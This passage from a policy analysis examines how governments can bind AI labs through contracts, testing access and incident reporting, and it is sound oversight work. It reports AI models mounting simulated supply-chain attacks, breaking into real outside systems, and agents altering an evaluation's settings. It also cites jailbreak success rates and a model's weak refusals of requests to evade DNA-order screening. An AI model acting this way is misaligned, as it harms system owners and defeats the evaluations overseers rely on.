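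The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company is due to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is due to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

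A lab could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no audit in 2028 without missing a deadline. It could also meet the January deadline with undemanding standards, because the standards are internal to the company. The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because a journalist can ask each lab on 1 January for the name of its auditor. But all six companies have the same deadlines, even though Nvidia mainly makes chips and Anthropic mainly develops models. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

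### What OpenAI owes its American buyer

The US government also has a contract with OpenAI, whose terms are easier to enforce. The General Services Administration (GSA) announced the agreement on 10 September 2026 as part of OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates for all federal agencies. GSA obtained 27 months of the same half-price usage that California later received. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives an end date of 31 December 2028.

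Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) describes further terms listed on GSA's page about the agreement. OpenAI must give GSA data on how much agencies use the product and how much they save. The agreement also includes a checkpoint after one year to assess progress, and it protects GSA's price against better offers to other customers.

GSA will know whether the data has arrived, and federal agencies can stop ordering at any time, as California's can. If GSA counts from the start date, the checkpoint falls around October 2027. There would then be 15 months left in the agreement, enough time to test a rival product.

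These terms are about money, though. Neither GSA's announcement nor Bot Mutiny's account of the page mentions frontier-safety tests, a penalty for late data or consequences for a bad result at the checkpoint. A state could adapt both terms for safety by asking for figures on serious failures along with the usage data and deciding at the checkpoint whether to keep buying.

Outsiders can read only part of the agreement. GSA's *OneGov IT* page publicly summarizes each offer, but only authenticated government users can download the sheet with the latest details. As OneGov approached its first anniversary, FedScoop found technology officials confused about how it works. A buyer should name an official to follow up on missing reports, or each office may assume that another is doing it.

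GSA has found it harder to write safeguards that would bind every AI supplier. On 6 March 2026 it proposed a standard clause that would have taken precedence over a seller's own terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Companies asked for more time, so GSA extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April and left the clause out of its next contract update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

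The agency published a revised version in June, with a title that now refers only to data in large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections in August, including that the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The OpenAI agreement includes what GSA calls its "AI terms and conditions", but the announcement doesn't specify whether these are the disputed clause.

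Even GSA, which oversees more than $126 billion of federal purchases, spent months arguing over one clause. A smaller buyer will save time by copying wording that labs have already accepted.

Renewals are a good time to add terms. GSA reached its October agreement with Anthropic when an earlier deal, already extended, was about to end (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA's *Buy SI* page lists Google's offer of its Gemini models at $0.47 per agency until February 2027, and a similar offer from xAI until March. Both companies will presumably want to keep those customers, so GSA could ask for a safety report before it renews.

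### Licensing without a licensing law

A state that can stop a lab from releasing a model has a stronger tool than any contract. The US government used such a power in June 2026, soon after Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order set up a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework for developers to discuss unreleased models with the government. The order ruled out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

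On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved its broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps are in effect a licensing system, which Congress never authorised. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it.

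The Center is a left-leaning think tank and much of its article attacks Trump, but its objection to secret rules would apply to any government. If officials don't publish their criteria, a lab can't know what it has to fix, and voters can't tell whether a delay was due to safety or to a minister's quarrel with the company. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to set the procedure, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

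Most countries could not copy Washington's approach, because the leading labs are American and could skip a small market. A country that wants to license frontier models should first pass a law with published criteria, a time limit for each decision and a right of appeal.

### Speed, candour and the case for law

Voluntary promises are quicker than legislation. The White House and six companies went from a signed accord to a list of dates in a little over two months, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. ChatGPT was released during those years, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text they had designed for something else.

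Wang and colleagues also credit voluntary measures with letting companies try different methods and use the same approach in countries with different legal systems. A company under no legal duty can focus on things other than reducing its legal risk. An engineer may speak more freely about a failed test to an official who can't fine her employer. This argument for candour is plausible, but the 2023 commitments are weak support for it because the companies published so little about several of them.

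The main argument for law is that companies face no penalty for breaking voluntary promises. A company can do half of what it promised, or describe its work so vaguely that nobody can tell whether it kept its word. After a signing ceremony, the public may also believe that someone has dealt with the problem. Even a well-meaning lab may struggle to keep an expensive promise if its competitors have made none, whereas a law would bind them all.

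Labs sometimes support legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* includes companies' existing voluntary commitments among the framework's building blocks. OpenAI has an interest in such a law, since one national law is easier to comply with than fifty state laws, and the company would like to influence its wording.

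Officials should choose a legal form based on whether they already know what they want. Nobody has a settled method for measuring how well a lab controls its most capable models, so a flexible memorandum is a sensible place to try out methods. Officials can already specify other requirements, such as a report by the first of the month or a telephone number that someone answers at night, and they gain nothing by leaving these voluntary. Where parliament is years away from passing a law, a contract is usually the quickest way to make such requirements binding.

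### From memorandum to contract

A government does not have to give up the speed of a memorandum to get a binding contract. It can sign a short memorandum now and put the conditions in an annex, which the parties later copy into any contract. For a ministry that wants AI tools in its schools, the memorandum could be this short:

1. The ministry and the company intend to explore the use of AI in schools. This memorandum has no legal force.
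2. The company will receive no payment, data or land under this memorandum.
3. Any contract between the parties will contain the conditions in the annex. The same conditions apply to every supplier.
4. Each side names one official. Together they will publish a progress note every six months.
5. The memorandum ends after 18 months unless the parties publicly renew it.

The second line stops the ministry from giving away its bargaining power before any condition is in force. Under the third, the lab knows the conditions from the first day but has no guarantee of winning the contract. The missing guarantee matters because many countries require open competition for large public purchases, so a minister there can't lawfully promise the contract to a favoured lab. The fourth would have exposed the lack of British trials after six months.

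The conditions become legally binding only once they are in the contract. A contract for €4 million a year might release €1 million each quarter, but only after the lab has sent the ministry the safety results listed in the annex. A clerk can check whether the results have arrived.

Lawyers should watch for three problems. First, English courts generally won't enforce a bare promise to negotiate, so a memorandum that only commits the parties to agree on safety later has little legal force. Second, many commercial contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which earlier promises no longer bind unless the contract repeats them, so a lab that accepted the annex in March could sign a contract without it in September and no longer be bound by it. Third, the lab's standard terms of service may contradict the annex, so the contract should state that the annex takes precedence, as GSA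 tried to do with its draft clause.

A contract can also build on promises a lab has made to others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already told the White House that they will hire auditors, so a ministry should offer them nothing for doing so. It could require a summary of the auditor's findings by 30 June 2027 and withhold a payment until it arrives. The White House set no deadline for finishing the audit, and this condition would create one.

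## Access to test the models

A lab that reports safety results to receive a payment still chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. A government that wants its own evidence needs evaluation access, which is the permission, tools and information to test a model before or after release.

Officials should check what a lab means by "access". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists "Trusted Access for Cyber" partnerships with EU bodies and eight countries, including Australia, Canada and Japan. These partnerships let defenders use OpenAI's models, which is different from permission to test them. Britain is the only foreign partner the company mentions in connection with testing.

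### Six kinds of access

A government can ask for any combination of the six kinds below. The staffing needs are rough estimates.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What it costs the lab | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model treats ordinary users, and how often its safeguards fail | Almost nothing | Two or three testers with ordinary accounts |
| Early access before release | The same, while the lab can still fix faults | Staff time, the risk of a leak and perhaps a delay | Testers free at short notice, with tests ready to run |
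| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Engineers to prepare it, and serious harm if someone steals the login | Specialists in hacking or biology, vetted staff and isolated computers |
| The model's written reasoning | Why the model took a step, and whether it suspected a test | Rivals could train their own models on leaked reasoning | People to read long records, and software to search them |
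| Internal test results | What the lab already knows, including faults | Embarrassment and legal risk | One or two experts who would notice a missing test |
| Staff to question | Why a result looks odd, and how to get the model's best performance | Hours of senior engineers' time | Someone who knows what to ask |

The state rarely needs a supercomputer to test a model, because the lab can run the model on its own machines and let testers connect to it. This way, the lab also doesn't have to hand over the model weights.

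Testing a model's public version and testing it without safeguards measure different things. Labs usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then add separate programs called classifiers, which block much of what the model lets through. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A government tester with an ordinary account would see mostly refusals and learn little about what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

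Some attackers would probably try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice the odds should be lower, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

A model's written reasoning is most useful to testers who want to know why it did something. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into imitation open-source projects. It attacked the projects in 29.2% of the simulations and touched no real systems (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A model that misread its instructions needs a different fix from one that understood the harm and went ahead, and its reasoning may help testers tell the two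 apart. However, the reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its decision, and most labs show the public only a summary of it.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

AISI's best-known recent test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find.

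Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

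The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Their cyber safeguards were also off, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. But the test was meant to measure what the models could do once someone had defeated the safeguards, which testers could not have measured through an ordinary account.

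Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000, which almost any government could afford. Building the network was the expensive part, and Zero Energy may already be too easy to show a difference between this model and the next. A state that wants to run such tests itself has to pay a team to keep making harder ones.

A biological test of the same model led to a change before release. SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the public did. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) compares versions of the underlying model with different safeguards switched on. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Previous models tested before release had refused all such requests.

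SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. After its report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. Before that, the model had very little protection apart from the classifiers. Ordinary users would not have noticed, because the full set of safeguards blocked the requests throughout, but the weakness would have been exposed to anyone who got past the classifiers and to trusted customers for whom OpenAI had switched them off.

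### How Britain gets its access

Britain's institute depends on voluntary access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading labs agreed to work with governments on testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not given the institute early access to their latest models. An Anthropic co-founder told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

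Access has improved since then, probably because the institute has become more useful to the labs. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered hacking ability and safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute ran Zero Energy on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, finishing four days before the launch. It published the results on 1 December, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences.

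When access is voluntary, the lab decides the timing. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short account of its safety tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They objected to the late report and to Google's failure to say whether governments had tested the model.

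Google replied in TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by AISI, though it also said it had given AISI the model only after the release. The wording of the commitments partly supported Google. Companies had promised to explain how, "if at all", outside bodies such as governments took part in assessing risks, but they had set no date for the explanation and had not promised AISI a test before each launch. The parliamentarians still had a fair complaint, because a safety report that arrives weeks after release can't help someone deciding whether to adopt the model on the day it comes out.

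### American testing and the 30-day window

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. A lab that already prepares such a version for Washington can offer it to another government with little extra work, though it will still worry about leaks.

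President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second, voluntary route for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, according to Freshfields' *Trump Executive Order on AI* (2026). A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The government must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property.

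President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results, but Trump's order does not. In August, lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

The length of the window was negotiated. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). SecureBio needed 18 days from first access to final report, including a round of changes. Labs therefore already manage the kind of access a foreign government would need if it asked for about three weeks. If its tests run during the American window, they need not delay the release, although the US government may want a say in who else sees the model.

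### Legal powers in Europe, shared methods in Japan

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission compel access to general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the company behind a model. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the company's interface or by other technical means, and this can include access to the source code. A company that refuses risks the same fines as one that breaks the Act's other rules on these models. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

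These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and do not require a lab to wait for approval before launch. Before then, the Commission had negotiated for access to Anthropic's Mythos. It confirmed an agreement on 1 June, about two months after the model appeared, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. An EU member state cannot use the Commission's powers itself, though its market regulator can ask the Commission to act. A member state that wants its own early access still has to negotiate.

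Japan's agreement with Anthropic, signed in October 2025, is mostly about testing methods. Werner (2025), in *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint*, says the two sides will exchange information and good practice on testing, and work towards benchmarks that other countries can use. This is a sensible start for an institute that is still building its skills. But officials can compare methods for years without testing an unreleased model, and Werner's account mentions no right to test one.

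### Australia's text and Anthropic's account

Anthropic's agreement with the Australian Government sounds stronger in the company's announcement than in the memorandum both sides signed. On testing, the memorandum provides only for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, to promote "a shared understanding" of AI's capabilities and risks. The words "test" and "evaluation" do not appear in it, and the only access it mentions is to Anthropic's infrastructure, for local industry and researchers.

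On the day of signing, Anthropic described the same clause as "a commitment to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute". It said it would share findings on its models' abilities and risks, and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It compared the deal with its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, where it said early access had helped governments form an independent view.

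| | Signed memorandum | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity | Technical exchanges and collaborations | Joint safety and security evaluations |
| Information | A shared understanding of abilities and risks | Anthropic will share its findings |
| Early access | Not mentioned | Mentioned as part of similar arrangements elsewhere |
| Status | A statement of intent without legal effect | "A commitment" |

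Both accounts can be true. "Collaborations" is broad enough to include joint tests, and the memorandum allows separate arrangements on specific subjects, so the details may be in an unpublished document. Still, Anthropic could decline every joint test and comply with the memorandum.

Neither side appears to have published a joint evaluation in the eight months since, though they may have run one privately, as safety institutes often do. To clear this up, an Australian official could send Anthropic its own announcement and ask it to add in writing which model the two sides will test next, when, and with what access. Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse because it has already said publicly that it will take part.

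### Options for a state without testers

Most governments have nobody who could build anything like Zero Energy, and they don't need to. The cheapest option is to read what others have published. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on launch day, covers the model's biological, chemical and cyber abilities, its capacity to improve AI systems, and its safeguards. Private evaluators also publish results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the hardest category. Readers should ask who paid for an evaluation and whether the lab could edit it. SecureBio says that OpenAI advised it on getting the best performance from the model, but that SecureBio kept control of its methods.

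Unpublished results are harder to get. Britain's institute shared its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two governments. A smaller state could seek a similar agreement, but it would usually also need the lab's consent, because testers sign confidentiality terms. The lab can give that consent in one sentence of the deal: "The Company permits any government institute that tests its models to share the results with the Ministry in confidence."

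A ministry can ask for audit reports in the same way, particularly from the labs that have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. It should ask for the full report, or at least the auditor's own summary, because the lab's summary may leave out the worst findings.

A small state can test models in its own languages better than anyone else can. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, safety institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The method is simple enough for a university department. Iceland's education ministry, for example, could write 300 requests that an AI school assistant should refuse, in English and Icelandic. If the model refused 290 in English but only 255 in Icelandic, the ministry would have found a fault that the lab's own testers may have missed. Two fluent speakers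 could do this in a few weeks with an ordinary account and no security clearance.

### A testing clause

A government with a testing institute could adapt the clause below for a purchasing contract. A government without a testing institute could name a partner institute or a private evaluator instead.

1. **Models.** This clause covers any new model that the Company plans to offer in the country and that outperforms its previous best on its own tests. It also covers any later change that weakens a covered model's safeguards.
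2. **Notice.** The Company tells the Institute the planned release date at least 30 days ahead and gives it access at least 21 days ahead. If the Company changes the model or its safeguards in that period, it supplies the new version at least five working days before release.
3. **Access.** The Company supplies the version it plans to release, a version without safeguards, the model's full written reasoning and the results of its own safety tests. It names an engineer who answers questions within two working days.
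4. **Security.** Only vetted staff on a list agreed with the Company may use this access, on computers the Institute controls. The Institute keeps a record of every session and reports any leak to the Company within 24 hours.
5. **Publication.** The Institute may publish its findings from the day of release. The Company has ten working days before publication to comment, and may ask the Institute to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. It may not remove or change the conclusions.
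6. **Danger.** A model fails if, with its release safeguards on, it gives serious help with a task on the confidential list in the annex. The Institute tells the Company within 24 hours. The Company does not offer the model in the country until it has fixed the fault and the Institute has tested it again, which the Institute must do within ten working days. A minister may waive this rule by publishing the reasons.
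7. **Older models.** The Company keeps the previous model available to the Government for six months after each release.
8. **Payment.** The Government releases each quarterly payment only if the Company has met its obligations under this clause.

Labs should find most of this familiar. They already supply versions without safeguards to American and British testers, and the 21-day access period is shorter than the US maximum of 30 days. A lab may try to withhold the model's reasoning or let testers view it only under supervision. A government could accept supervised viewing if its testers can still read everything they need. A small state that asks for all of paragraph 3 will probably have to settle for less, and the version without safeguards will probably be the first thing it has to give up, because a lab must trust the state's security before supplying it.

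The danger test applies to the version that people will use, including its safeguards. If the annex banned the ability itself, GPT-6.2 Astra would fail, because OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical" and released it with safeguards. A government may reasonably think that no safeguards are reliable enough for such a model. The government can write the stricter test, but it should expect the lab to refuse or to leave the country out of the launch.

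### Testing without a power to delay

Sceptics object that a government that can only test a model has little influence over its release. AISI's experience gives them some support. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest network in every run, and OpenAI launched the model four days later. Nothing public suggests that the result changed the launch date. Testing can even help a lab's marketing, if the public takes it as government approval.

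SecureBio had no power to delay anything either, yet OpenAI strengthened the model after reading its findings. Labs have their own reasons to fix a fault that an outsider shows them, especially when the outsider may publish. But OpenAI made that repair within its existing schedule. A lab may be much less willing to wait three months for a fix, and if a government could only publish its objections, the lab might release the model anyway.

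A credible threat can change that. The Center for American Progress sees the June export controls on Anthropic's models as one reason OpenAI agreed to limit its launch of GPT-5.6. Few other governments could make such a threat.

A smaller government does control its own purchases. Suppose a tax office uses a model to draft letters, and the lab releases a successor that fails the danger test. The office can refuse to upgrade, but only if the lab keeps the old model running. Labs regularly retire old models, so without paragraph 7 the office might have to choose between a model that failed the test and no model.

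## Incident reporting

Even a carefully tested model can fail once people are using it, and the state then needs to know quickly. Politicians often confuse two kinds of notice. In an incident report, a lab tells a government that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, escaped its limits, or helped someone commit a serious crime. In a police referral, the lab tells the police that a particular user may be about to hurt someone.

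Reports about individual users and reports about model faults need different recipients, because a safety institute can't act usefully on the name of a troubled teenager and local police can't fix a model. The terms below are a reasonable starting point for a negotiator.

| | Incident report | Police referral |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model causes or nearly causes serious harm, escapes its limits or serves a serious crime | A user's conversations suggest that the user may kill or badly injure someone |
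| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in danger | At once if an attack seems close, otherwise within 24 hours of a reviewer's decision |
| Recipient | The safety institute or a named ministry official | A named police unit |
| Contents | The model, the event, the dates, the harm and the repair | The user's identity, the worrying passages and the reviewer's reasons |
| Confidentiality | Officials protect trade secrets and publish a summary later | Only the police see names; the ministry sees totals |

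One event can call for both a warning to the police and a report to the safety institute. If a chatbot helps a user plan an attack, the lab should warn the police before the attack and tell the institute how the model came to help.

### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a general deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those reports will go to a new office inside the state's financial regulator.

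The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, property or rights.

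Suppose a lab discovers on 1 March that its AI agents have broken into a hospital's computers. Nobody is hurt and the hospital stays open. A 72-hour deadline would fall on 4 March, the European code's five-day deadline on 6 March and California's 15-day deadline on 16 March.

But California's law might not cover the break-in. Its definition of a reportable incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. New York's definition is similar. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside both, so a negotiator who copies only the deadline may never receive a report of one.

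California also exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. A ministry could offer a lab similar protection to encourage frank reports.

### Who heard about the 2026 break-ins

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests, and it describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). British government testers separately reported another case. According to CNN, Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three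 companies.

These dates show when the incidents became public, but not when each lab discovered a break-in, told the system's owner, or first contacted a government. An official needs those three dates to judge whether a report was late, so a contract should require the lab to state them in every report.

Anthropic's assessment is a good example of what a fuller report should contain. It gives a cause (a test environment connected to the internet by mistake) and evaluates how the models behaved, including whether they tried to hide what they had done. It found no such attempt in the four cases. But a government that used Claude without a reporting clause could have first learned about the incidents from the news.

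Some failures have no outside victim to report them. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July and changed the settings of an evaluation. A state will hear about such an event only if the lab reports it, and the lab would not have to if the definition of a reportable incident covered only damage outside the company.

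### Sending the partner state a copy

A small state can get much of what it needs from one sentence in the agreement requiring the lab to send the ministry a copy of every incident report at the same time as it files the report with any regulator. This adds almost no work for the lab, which has already investigated the incident and written the report. The ministry also benefits from Californian and European law without the state having to pass its own.

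The lab's lawyers will probably raise confidentiality. A report that is exempt from disclosure in California might not be exempt under the partner state's freedom-of-information law, so the ministry should check this before the talks and promise only what its law allows. Some reports may also contain information that the first government has classified. If the law permits, the lab can then tell the ministry that such a report exists without revealing its contents.

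The copy clause does not cover incidents that no regulator requires the lab to report. It works best as a supplement to the state's own short definition of an incident, or as a fallback if the lab refuses that definition.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

The clearest evidence on police referrals comes from Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

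OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered a ban and a referral. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy later wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. It then reported that account to the police.

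OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who decided against a referral. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 survivors and witnesses sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 2 September. Their complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about that department's head "absolutely false" and said that public relations plays no part in such decisions. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

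It is also uncertain whether a referral would have stopped the attack. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have, but officers would have had to find grounds to act and then keep watching someone for eight months. The conversations are not public, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was.

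### From a summons to written commitments

After the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the Canadian police, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa (Osman, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, 2026). After the meeting on 24 February, Solomon said that OpenAI had presented "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The Logic reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not do so very quickly.

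In a letter that arrived two days after the meeting, O'Leary said OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better directions to local crisis services, and stronger detection of banned users who return.

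Solomon spoke to Altman on 4 March and announced another list of promises. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the list closely resembled the letter. It also contained new items. Solomon said that Altman had agreed to review old cases under the new criteria and pass any missed ones to the RCMP. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

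According to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI would also report on its systems for identifying dangerous users, and the minister would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model. On 10 April, Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. "We will get accountability," he promised (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

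The institute does not appear to have published that report by early December. It may have advised Solomon privately, which was its original task. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute did publish a post in July on what information AI evaluators should share.

The public evidence on OpenAI's main commitments is thin.

| Commitment | Date | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Refer more threats to the police | February | OpenAI says it changed its criteria; no outside check seems to be public |
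| Give Canadian police a direct contact | February, repeated in March | No published account of its use |
| Direct users to local crisis services | February, repeated in March | No published results |
| Detect banned users who return | February | OpenAI promised a report on its systems in March; it does not appear to be public |
| Review old cases | March, according to Solomon | OpenAI did not specifically confirm it; no published results |
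| Let the Canadian institute examine its work | March | Solomon says the institute gained access to the protocols in April |

OpenAI may have done everything on the list. But the letter and Solomon's announcement had the same weakness as Britain's memorandum. They set no date for most of the commitments and named nobody to tell the public whether the company had kept them.

### British Columbia goes to court

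In July, British Columbia hired lawyers in Vancouver and California to examine a case against OpenAI (B.C. government, 2026). When survivors filed their complaints in September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in a statement that the commitments by Altman and O'Leary had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected (B.C. government, 2026). Her criticism mainly concerned help for victims and for the community's rebuilding, which O'Leary's letter had not promised.

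The province filed its lawsuit in California on 21 September. Sharma said that day that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). O'Leary had promised to cooperate with the police investigation, a narrower commitment than handing records to a government preparing to sue. A reporting clause should settle in advance who can see such records after an attack, because once a lawsuit is likely, a company's lawyers will advise it to share as little as possible.

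### Bill C-34 stops short of a duty

Fraser's threat to legislate led to Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers large chatbot services. As introduced, section 17 requires a new Digital Safety Commission to write guidelines on when companies "should" notify the RCMP, but the bill does not require a chatbot company to tell the police about a dangerous user. The guidelines would apply where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" OpenAI looked for in 2025.

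Section 58 would require each chatbot company to submit a safety plan describing its criteria for police referrals, "if any", along with the number of referrals it made and which agencies received them. The public version would leave out the circumstances of each referral. Researchers could then compare companies of similar size and ask, for example, why one had made four referrals in a year and another ninety.

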